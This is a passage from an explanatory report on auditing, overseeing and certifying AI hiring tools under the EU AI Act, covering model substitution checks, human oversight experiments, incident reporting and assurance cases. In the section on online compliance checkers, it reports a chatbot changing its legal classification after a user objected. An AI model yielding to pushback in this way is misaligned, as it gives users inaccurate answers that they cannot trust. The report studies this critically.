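The auditor can guard against data selected by the provider by choosing the records itself. The provider supplies a complete list of application numbers, the auditor draws a random sample, and the provider then supplies those files. The auditor should also compare the length of the list with a count from another source, such as the employers' own records, because a random sample from an incomplete list is still unrepresentative.

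The auditor can check whether the copy supplied for the audit matches the system in use by submitting CVs through the ordinary application page and comparing the scores with those from the copy. If all 300 scores in a sample of 300 match, the two systems probably differ on no more than about 1% of similar CVs. This works best with real CVs, used with their owners' consent, because the provider cannot easily tell them apart from other applications.

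Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. EU product law lets them obtain samples under a cover identity. Under Article 77, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documents do not show whether a violation occurred.

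These powers address most of the tricks described above, but an authority also needs staff who can use them. New York's experience suggests that such staff may be harder to get than the powers.

### Mathematical proofs about a model

Cryptography is another way to detect a substituted model. The provider first publishes a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, which would change if anyone altered even one of them. The auditor tests the model that matches this fingerprint. From then on, the provider attaches a "zero-knowledge proof" to each score, showing that the same model produced it from that candidate's CV. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters, so the provider keeps its trade secrets.

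Such a proof shows that the audited model calculated the score, but not that the audit was sound or that the employer used the score. The employer could also delete part of a CV before it reaches the model. Creating a proof takes far more computing power than calculating the score. This is a minor obstacle for a simple CV tool but a serious one for a large language model.

Formal verification concerns the model's behaviour. A test of matched CVs tries some examples, whereas a verifier tries to prove a statement about every possible input. For a CV tool *f*, the statement might be that sex never changes the result:

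*f*(*x*, woman) = *f*(*x*, man) for every set of other facts *x*

If a tool adds 10 points for a diploma and deducts 5 for a career gap, it is trivial to prove that changing only a person's sex leaves the score unchanged, because sex is not in the formula. The proof is much harder for a neural network. In a common design, each artificial neuron either passes on a signal or outputs zero, so 100 neurons can have up to 2^100 combinations of states, about 10^30. Verification software rules out large sets of combinations at once instead of checking each one.

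Biswas and Rajan (2023) tested a verifier called Fairify on 25 neural networks that make predictions from tables of personal data, for example about income or credit. These networks were tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters. For each part of the possible input data, Fairify returns a proof of equal treatment, a pair of people who differ in the protected characteristic and get different results, or no answer within the time limit. Such a pair gives the developer a specific case of unequal treatment to examine.

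A proof is stronger evidence than any number of passed tests, but only for the stated property. The simple tool above can be proved to ignore sex, but it could still discriminate indirectly because it deducts points for career gaps. For a tool that reads whole CVs, even stating the property is difficult, because someone would have to define what the same CV would look like if a man had written it, including the name, the school and the parental leave.

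### Who should pay the auditor

An auditor paid by the company usually gets better access, but may lose the client by reporting bad news. Journalists, campaigners and academics do not have that problem, but often have to work with the system's outputs alone. Regulators with enough staff can demand access and impose penalties.

*AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) compares audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaigners, consultants and academics, and finds that only some led to accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises their evidence that audits outside academia often brought sanctions or changes. In 2023, for example, the UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data. Birhane and colleagues also warn of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to look accountable without becoming so.

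This evidence supports giving auditors a clear purpose and someone able to act on what they find. It is weaker evidence about whether it matters who pays them. Researchers may miss regulators' investigations that end in nothing, because those that end in fines are better known. Regulators also have different legal powers from consultants, in addition to being paid by different people.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013), which Wright and colleagues cite on false data in audits. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central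 fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered. New York could still copy the whole arrangement. Employers would pay a fee to the city, the city would assign the auditors, and its staff would recalculate a random sample of impact ratios from the original records. Repeating an audit would be less informative if it had found a complaints procedure effective, because two honest auditors could disagree about that.

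## Checking the system in use

An audit examines a system at one point in time, and audits often take place once a year. Between audits, providers and deployers rely on two other safeguards, human oversight and monitoring. Human oversight means that a person can correct the system's mistakes, and many of FRA's interviewees relied on it. Monitoring looks for problems across many decisions.

### What the Act expects of overseers

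Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For the CV tool, the firm must let recruiters override a score, and the council must choose recruiters who know when to do so.

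Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The provider must help overseers stay aware of it, but awareness may not prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them and whether the available interventions work. The council's process fails on detectability. Its recruiters read only the top-scoring half of the applications, so they might notice an unqualified applicant with a high score but would never see a qualified one with a low score. In the first trial, the tool screened out 100 qualified people, and the recruiters could not have caught any of these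 errors, however skilled they were.

### The experiment with 1,411 professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a small loan to pay back.

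The researchers used the results to train two kinds of system to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind, which used gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither attribute.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly gave them advice from the fair system, advice from the generic system or no advice. They told participants which system their advice came from, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

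The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without advice, they favoured women over men with similar characteristics. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

Automation bias does not explain these results well. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. But weak influence can still do damage. If a system always prefers the man, and recruiters choosing between equally good women and men follow it 55% of the time, 45 women get jobs for every 55 men, a ratio of 0.82.

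Participants relied heavily on their own preferences. They said interviews, income and education mattered most, and they tended to prefer applicants from their own country. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also believed they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it.

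The experiment is strong evidence that a human decision-maker does not automatically correct a biased system. It is weaker evidence about trained overseers whose job includes looking for discrimination, because the researchers paid participants for picking good performers but not for treating applicants equally.

### When overseers did catch errors

Workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores workers had seen with the ones the model should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval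 to override it. Their decisions were therefore better than if the county had applied every score automatically.

The main difference from the European experiment is probably the information people had. Hotline workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history, so a wrong score might conflict with something they knew. The European professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic system also used. The type of error also mattered, because a wildly wrong score looks odd, while a small, consistent deduction for being a woman does not stand out in any single case.

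Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, has produced similar findings. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that performed better with a person involved than they did alone, and notes that people can contribute context and expertise. None of this evidence shows that overseers treat different groups equally, and the hotline study did not establish whether children were safer.

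### How the council could test its recruiters

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments that test whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist can confirm that the council has named two recruiters and trained them. The council could plant mistakes to find out whether the recruiters catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers: the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and people miss.

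Suppose the council changes its process so that the recruiters spend a minute on each of the 1,000 low-scoring applications, which takes about 17 of the 150 hours that the tool saves. To test the recruiters, a colleague prepares a batch of 600 low-scoring applications. Of these, 540 come from unqualified people. The other 60 are invented applications from qualified people, half of them women, with scores that the colleague has set too low. The recruiters overturn the low scores for 45 of the 60, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%.

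That would be a large improvement, but the results for women and men differ:

| | Qualified women | Qualified men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened out by the tool in the first trial | 60 of 400 (15%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Planted errors that the recruiters caught | 19 of 30 (63%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Still screened out if they catch real errors at the same rates | 22 (5.5%) | 5 (1.3%) |

Both groups are now much better off, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 5 points to about 4. A qualified woman is now about four times as likely as a qualified man to lose her chance, up from 1.5 times. Because the test used only 30 planted errors per group, the difference in catch rates could be from about 1 to 43 points, so the council should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about its recruiters.

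The council also has to count unnecessary overrides, since a recruiter who overrode every rejection would catch every planted error. If the recruiters also advance 54 of the 540 unqualified applicants in the test, they would advance about 90 of the 900 in a real round. These mistakes mean some extra reading here, but in a welfare office a wrong override could send an innocent person to investigators.

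Asking recruiters how confident they feel cannot replace such a test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents writing code. The supervisors inspected the output and ran tests, but often not the test that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, but the share of defects they found varied widely.

Planted errors should be about as common as real ones, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The recruiters should not know which batches contain planted errors. The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a high catch rate for misread diplomas is weak evidence that recruiters would catch penalties for career gaps.

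If the recruiters do badly, the council could have them judge each application before they see its score, or ask them to give a reason when they agree with the tool as well as when they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists both measures, along with checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. It also recommends that overriding the tool should not hurt a recruiter's career, as it might if a manager counts applications per hour. The council would need about 250 planted errors under each procedure to find out whether a new one raises the catch rate from 75% to 85%.

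### What providers must monitor and report

Overseers look at individual cases. Article 72 also requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, from deployers or other sources, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The technical documentation must include the provider's plan for doing this. The 2026 amendment dropped a binding template for the plan. The Commission must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. That is three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

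Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The provider normally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority.

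Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this narrowly. It would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", such as a recruitment system excluding candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission reasons that authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page updated after the 2026 amendment, still lists the guidance as a draft.

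The draft treats health and rights differently. An AI error that lengthens one patient's hospital stay can count as a serious incident, but if the CV tool discriminates against one woman by rejecting her because she is pregnant, the provider would probably not have to report it. The draft's reading of the Act is open to challenge, because the Act requires harm to health to be "serious" but does not use that word for infringements of rights.

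It is also unclear who would notice that an infringement is large. In the council's first trial, the tool screened out 20 more qualified women than men. If fifty councils had the same result, the difference would total 1,000, but each council would see only its own 20, if it checked. The provider could add up the results, but the time limit for reporting starts only once it becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never compares women and men may never become aware of it, and Article 72 does not list the comparisons it must make.

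### Why a rejected applicant cannot see the pattern

An injured patient usually knows about the injury, but each of the 60 qualified women the tool screened out knows only that she did not get an interview, which is what usually happens when 2,000 people apply for 40 jobs. Even the council, with all the data, could not say which of them lost their chance because of the gap, since the tool would still have screened out 40 if it had treated them like the men.

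Complaints are therefore an unreliable warning of problems. If each of the 60 women had a 1% chance of complaining, there would be about a 55% chance (0.99^60) that the council received no complaints.

### Incident reports on medical devices

Medicine's incident reports on AI are still poor, even though medicine has far longer experience of incident reporting and injuries are easier to notice than rights violations. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's database of device problems for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

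Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most-reported product types account for only 82%. The microbe system and the glucose meter were not necessarily the most dangerous products, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. The database also does not record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm.

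Much of the basic information was missing. None of the 943 reports gave the place where the problem occurred, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on devices in general, 22% lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. Some classifications were also misleading. The two reports filed as deaths both concerned the glucose meter, but nothing in their descriptions suggested that it had caused either death.

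Other studies found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* traced 489 adverse events to 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. *From model failure to system harm* found that 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm, but such reports can't be used to estimate reliably how often harm occurs. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out that researchers also struggle to find the relevant reports because device classifications have no codes for AI.

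A lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA database and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 devices. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices, yet 22 of the 43 devices that had been recalled were among those 826.

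Some faults would not show up even in complete reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares all the predictions with the diagnoses. Discrimination by a CV tool likewise appears only when someone compares its results for many applicants. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send regulators quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data and conditions of use. These updates would not depend on anyone noticing an injury.

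### Records that would reveal a change in the CV tool

The council could keep five kinds of record:

| Record | What it contains | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of each application | The tool's version, the facts it read from the CV, the score, any override and the reason | The tool misreads some diplomas |
| Fixed test set | Scores for the same 200 invented CVs in every round | The tool itself has changed |
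| Group totals | Applications, selections, overrides, interviews and job offers by group | A gap is growing, and at which stage |
| Sample of rejections | How many of 100 random low-scoring applicants are qualified | The tool is screening out more qualified people |
| Complaints | The subject, the reply and whether the decision changed | A problem that nobody thought to count |

The Act requires only part of this. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. With three recruitment rounds a year, six months of logs could cover only one or two. The council can keep group totals for longer without storing everyone's CV. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's full report, recommends recording the reasons for overrides and showing decision-makers data on their own performance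 and biases.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply in each round, and for three rounds the tool selects 49% of the women and 51% of the men. In the fourth round it selects 46% and 54%, so the observed gap rises from 2 points to 8. If the council compares the fourth round only with the third, the interval for the increase runs from about −0.2 to +12.2 points, and chance could explain it. If it compares the fourth round with all three earlier rounds together, the interval runs from about 0.9 to 11.1 points, so the underlying gap has probably grown.

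The fixed test set then helps find the cause. If the 200 invented CVs get different scores from before, the firm has changed the tool, whether or not it told the council. If their scores are the same, the applicants or the jobs have probably changed.

To check for wrongly rejected applicants, a recruiter should also read 100 random low-scoring applications without seeing the scores. At nine minutes each, this takes 15 hours. The first trial suggests that about 10 of the 100 would be qualified. If the recruiter finds 20, the tool has probably become worse at recognising qualified applicants.

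Complaints are most useful for suggesting what to check next. Deployers will have to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and applicants significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in it. Anyone can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Suppose the council usually receives three complaints per round and now receives nine. If nothing had changed, it would receive nine or more in only about 0.4% of rounds. If seven of the nine come from people with foreign diplomas, the council can check the logs to see how the tool read those diplomas, even if it had never counted these applicants as a group.

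Complaints alone may not reveal why people were treated badly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, complaints led the National Ombudsman to report in 2017 that the tax authority had treated about 230 families unfairly. The families knew that their payments had stopped, but they could not see the tax authority's risk model. It took until 2020 for the data protection authority, which could examine the tax authority's systems, to find that the model had unlawfully used nationality.

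## Assembling and judging the file of evidence

By December 2027 the firm that makes the CV tool may have trial results, a list of risks, a bias profile and a plan for monitoring the tool in use. To sell a new version for hiring, it then has to turn this material into a formal declaration that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements.

### From test results to the CE mark

The firm first assembles the technical documentation required by Annex IV of the Act. This includes the tool's purpose, how the developers built it, where the data came from, how the firm managed the risks and how people can oversee the tool. The file must also contain test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The firm must keep the file for ten years after the tool goes on sale.

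Internal control then consists of three checks. The firm verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, meets Article 17. It examines the file to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the file.

Providers of biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the notified body that already examines the product also checks compliance with the AI Act.

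When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines both the quality management system and the file. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can ask for the training data and, as a last resort, for access to the model. The certificate it issues lasts at most four years. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, much as New York's employers choose their auditors, but national authorities decide who may act as one and can withdraw that status.

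After the assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

| Document or mark | What it attests | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | What the provider built, tested and found | Whether these were the right tests |
| Internal control | The provider considers its own file sufficient | Whether an outsider would agree |
| Notified body's certificate | An outside body found that the file and the quality system meet the requirements | How deployers will use the system |
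| Declaration of conformity | The provider takes legal responsibility for meeting the requirements | Whether anyone else has checked |
| CE mark | The provider has completed the procedure | How well the system works, and for whom |

A council that receives the CV firm's documentation, assessment, declaration and mark still has only the firm's own opinion. The firm has a reason to be careful, though, because authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties.

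### What a harmonised standard changes

A provider may meet the requirements in its own way, but it then has to persuade an authority that its method is good enough. If it follows a cited harmonised standard instead, the law presumes compliance, and an authority that disagrees has to show where the system falls short.

Manufacturers that rely on cited standards are presumed compliant, but an authority can rebut that presumption with evidence. The European Commission's description of them as "automatically deemed compliant" is therefore slightly too strong. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health or fundamental rights.

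So far the Commission has cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. The draft failed its first vote, and voting on a later text closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

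EN 18286 applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. If the CV firm follows it, an authority has less reason to question whether the firm has proper procedures for testing its products and correcting faults. However, a firm can follow good procedures and still have a tool that disadvantages women, whether or not it detects the problem. The standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and bias (prEN 18283) address this problem more directly, but both are still drafts.

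Some providers also advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how an organisation manages its AI work. The European Commission ruled out using this standard for Article 17 because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differ fundamentally from the Act's. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. A lawsuit from a rejected applicant would be a risk in that sense, whereas the Act is concerned with the harm to the applicant.

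ISO/IEC 42001 also has practical gaps. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including its conformity assessment. A comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, finds no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001 or in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is some evidence that the CV firm is well organised, but hardly any evidence about the CV tool, because the certifier may never have tested it.

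### Who writes the standards

The people who write a cited standard have considerable influence, because it affects what thousands of providers have to prove. The AI standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions do their work. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the group objected that the public cannot find out who sits on the committee or whose interests they represent, that the minutes are secret, and that big technology companies dominate.

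In its reply, the European Commission accepts that it must monitor the process closely and check each standard before citing it. But it regards CEN and CENELEC as private organisations that decide their own procedures and technical content. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It also argues that releasing them would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

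The Commission also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude people who work for AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a fair objection to banning them, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret from the public.

On the balance of interests, the Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the results are on an internal platform, where even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. Counting experts would also not show who shapes the text, because companies can pay staff to attend every meeting, while the consumer, environmental, trade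 union and small business groups that receive EU funding for standards work still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

In April 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to meet Commission staff, partly to find out whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness (Anjinho (2026)). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews their work in a meaningful way. Anjinho still urged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and publicised this request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

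The Commission's review provides some check on the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each covered. One of their criteria was that a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". If the Commission applies that criterion strictly, prEN 18228 may have difficulty passing, because it lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

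### Certifying an emotion recognition system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out self-assessment on a real design. The system comes from an art installation in which a webcam records a viewer's face and a film changes according to the emotion the software detects. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six dimensions: fairness, reliability, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and human autonomy and control.

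The original software was no longer in development, so the researchers rebuilt it. The rebuilt model identified the correct emotion out of four (anger, fear, calm and surprise) in 54% of pictures, compared with 25% for random guessing. However, its average confidence was only 27%. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4 (about 1.39), which a model reaches when it considers all four emotions equally likely. Nobody had noticed this uncertainty because the documents from the earlier assessment contained accuracy figures and confusion matrices, which don't show a model's confidence.

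The team then enlarged the model, added pictures, and labelled the faces by race, sex and age. The new model was right on 68% of the pictures, above a minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. The researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

The reliability result is less impressive than it looks. The new test included pictures from an extra collection, so the rise in accuracy may partly reflect easier pictures. The original model's low confidence may also partly reflect its training, which did not teach it to produce probabilities. If the new figures describe the same pictures, the new model is overconfident, because it is 79% confident but right only 68% of the time. The researchers count higher confidence as an improvement, although a wrong answer can do more damage when the model is confident in it.

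Accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.9 percentage points. For people aged 70 or over it was 46%, compared with more than 68% for everyone younger. The researchers did not find more pictures of older people and left the age gap uncorrected because older people were not the installation's main audience. They state that it would need fixing before certification for other uses. Yet they conclude that the gaps "remain within acceptable bounds across all tested categories", without saying how large an acceptable gap could be. A buyer who read only this conclusion would not learn that accuracy was much lower for older people.

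All these figures measure agreement with the labels on the pictures. They do not show that the model recognises what a person feels. The AI Act's preamble expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition.

Autischer and colleagues acknowledge the wider gaps. They examined only two of the six dimensions, for lack of time, and assessed their own work. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the procedure the law requires. A commercial provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a monitoring plan. The provider could not currently use internal control, because emotion recognition systems count as biometric systems and the standards that would allow internal control are incomplete. The study is good evidence that a structured assessment can lead developers to find and fix faults, especially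 if they run the system as well as read about it.

### Online compliance checkers

A small firm may begin with a free online tool that asks about its AI system and produces a report. One such tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* compared twelve tools and collected 48 reports by running six invented cases, including a CV-screening system, through eight questionnaires.

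Ten of the twelve tools cover the bans and the definition of high-risk systems, but only four or five cover each of the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers cover none of those requirements. The CV firm can use them to find out that its tool is high-risk, but they give it little help with the evidence it then needs. Only four of the eight questionnaires establish whether the user is a provider or a deployer, so the other four could give the firm and the council the same list of duties.

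The tools are also inconsistent. One treats any "real-time biometric identification" as banned, while another checks for its use by law enforcement in public places, which is much closer to what the Act prohibits. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models classified the same system as banned when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk on GPT-5. In another conversation, a tool changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The researchers agreed with the second answer, but an objection could also lead a tool to misclassify a banned system.

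None of the twelve tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Two calculate compliance scores, but these may be based on the user's answers or a comparison of documents rather than a test of the system. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is reasonable, but the reports often did not state which missing fact would settle the question.

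The researchers did not determine the correct legal answer for every report. Some of the tools were designed only to classify a system, so low coverage does not mean they classify badly. The researchers recommend using the reports for initial orientation and not as evidence of compliance. A reviewer who finds such a report in a technical file should treat it as the provider's own description of its system.

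### Building an assurance case

A complete file can contain hundreds of pages and still not explain why the results show that a system is safe or lawful. An assurance case provides that explanation through a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. The method spread after a public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people, recommended that operators present a written case for the safety of each platform. The AI Act does not require an assurance case.

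The author states a main claim and divides it into sub-claims that would together establish it. For each sub-claim, the author then gives the evidence and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the sub-claim. The case is easier to judge if the author also includes the best reason to doubt each sub-claim.

Suppose the main claim is that the council can use the current version of the CV tool for clerical jobs next year without putting qualified women at an unacceptable disadvantage. Before testing, the council set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap in wrong rejections. It also decided that recruiters would quickly read the low-scoring applications.

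| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool wrongly screens out women at most 5 points more often than men | 12% of 400 qualified women and 11% of 400 qualified men in the second trial | The recruiters judged correctly who was qualified | The gap could be as large as 5.4 points |
| Recruiters catch most of the tool's errors, for women and men | They caught 45 of 60 planted errors | Real errors resemble the planted ones | They caught 63% of the errors for women and 87% for men |
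| A woman with a wrong rejection can get it corrected | Staff corrected all 20 planted errors that volunteers complained about | Applicants know that a tool scored them and where to complain | A real applicant rarely knows that her rejection was a mistake |
| Next year's results will resemble the trial's | 200 invented CVs still get the same scores | Next year's applicants resemble this year's | The invented CVs can reveal a change in the tool but not in who applies |

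The first sub-claim fails by the council's own rule. Raising the limit to 6 would make it pass, but only by changing the rule after seeing the result. Testing more people would be better.

The first two rows together show another problem. If the recruiters caught real errors at the same rates as planted ones, 4.4% of qualified women and 1.5% of qualified men would still lose their chance. The recruiters would help both groups but widen the gap between them from 1 percentage point to about 3. Separate reports on the tool and the recruiters could easily leave this out.

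Several fairly strong sub-claims can also make a weak case. If the main claim depends on four sub-claims, and each is independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

Even a good version of this case would need a further sub-claim to settle whether the tool is lawful, namely that any remaining disadvantage is justified. The support for that sub-claim would be a legal opinion. The author should label it as an opinion and name the lawyer, so that nobody mistakes it for a test result.

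### Whether the format exposes weak evidence

The tool would look much better if the table left out its last two columns. The trial found no significant difference between women and men, the recruiters caught three-quarters of the errors, every complaint succeeded and the tool has not changed. These findings are all true, and a busy reader who saw only them might approve the tool.

This has happened with far more dangerous systems. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The review also found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

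Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe. Defenders of assurance cases can reply that an ordinary file has the same bias, which is harder to see there because readers cannot challenge an assumption that nobody wrote down. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them.

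Both arguments seem right, and the format probably helps only if somebody has a reason to use it critically. The council could ask someone who gains nothing from the purchase, such as an equality officer or a representative of disabled jobseekers, to write the column of doubts. It could also require the firm to state before each test which result would make it withdraw the claim. If the firm's sales team writes the assurance case after the contract is signed, it will probably just make the file look more convincing.

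### Questions for a reviewer

These questions apply to any file, whether or not it contains an assurance case:

- Which version, use and group of people does the claim cover? Providers often present a study of an earlier version, or of patients unlike the buyer's.
- Does the test measure the harm named in the heading? The American health algorithm predicted costs accurately, but patients needed it to predict illness.
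- Who set the pass mark, and when? If the limit first appears in the same report as the result, the provider may have chosen it to fit.
- How large a harm could the test have missed? "No significant difference" may only mean that the sample was small, so the file should give the interval.
- Who is missing from the data? Most of New York's published audits left out applicants whose sex or race the auditor did not know.
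- Who chose the records? A provider that picks them can leave out its worst customers without falsifying anything.
- Which other tests did the provider run? Twenty comparisons can produce three good ones by chance.
- Has anyone tested the people who are supposed to catch the errors? A file may name two trained overseers who never see the rejected applications.
- How many independent people have checked the result? A declaration, a CE mark and a report from an online checker may all repeat what the provider said about itself.
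- What finding would make the provider or deployer stop using the system? Amsterdam's officials ended their pilot when the results were bad. If a file contains no such condition, its authors can explain away any result.
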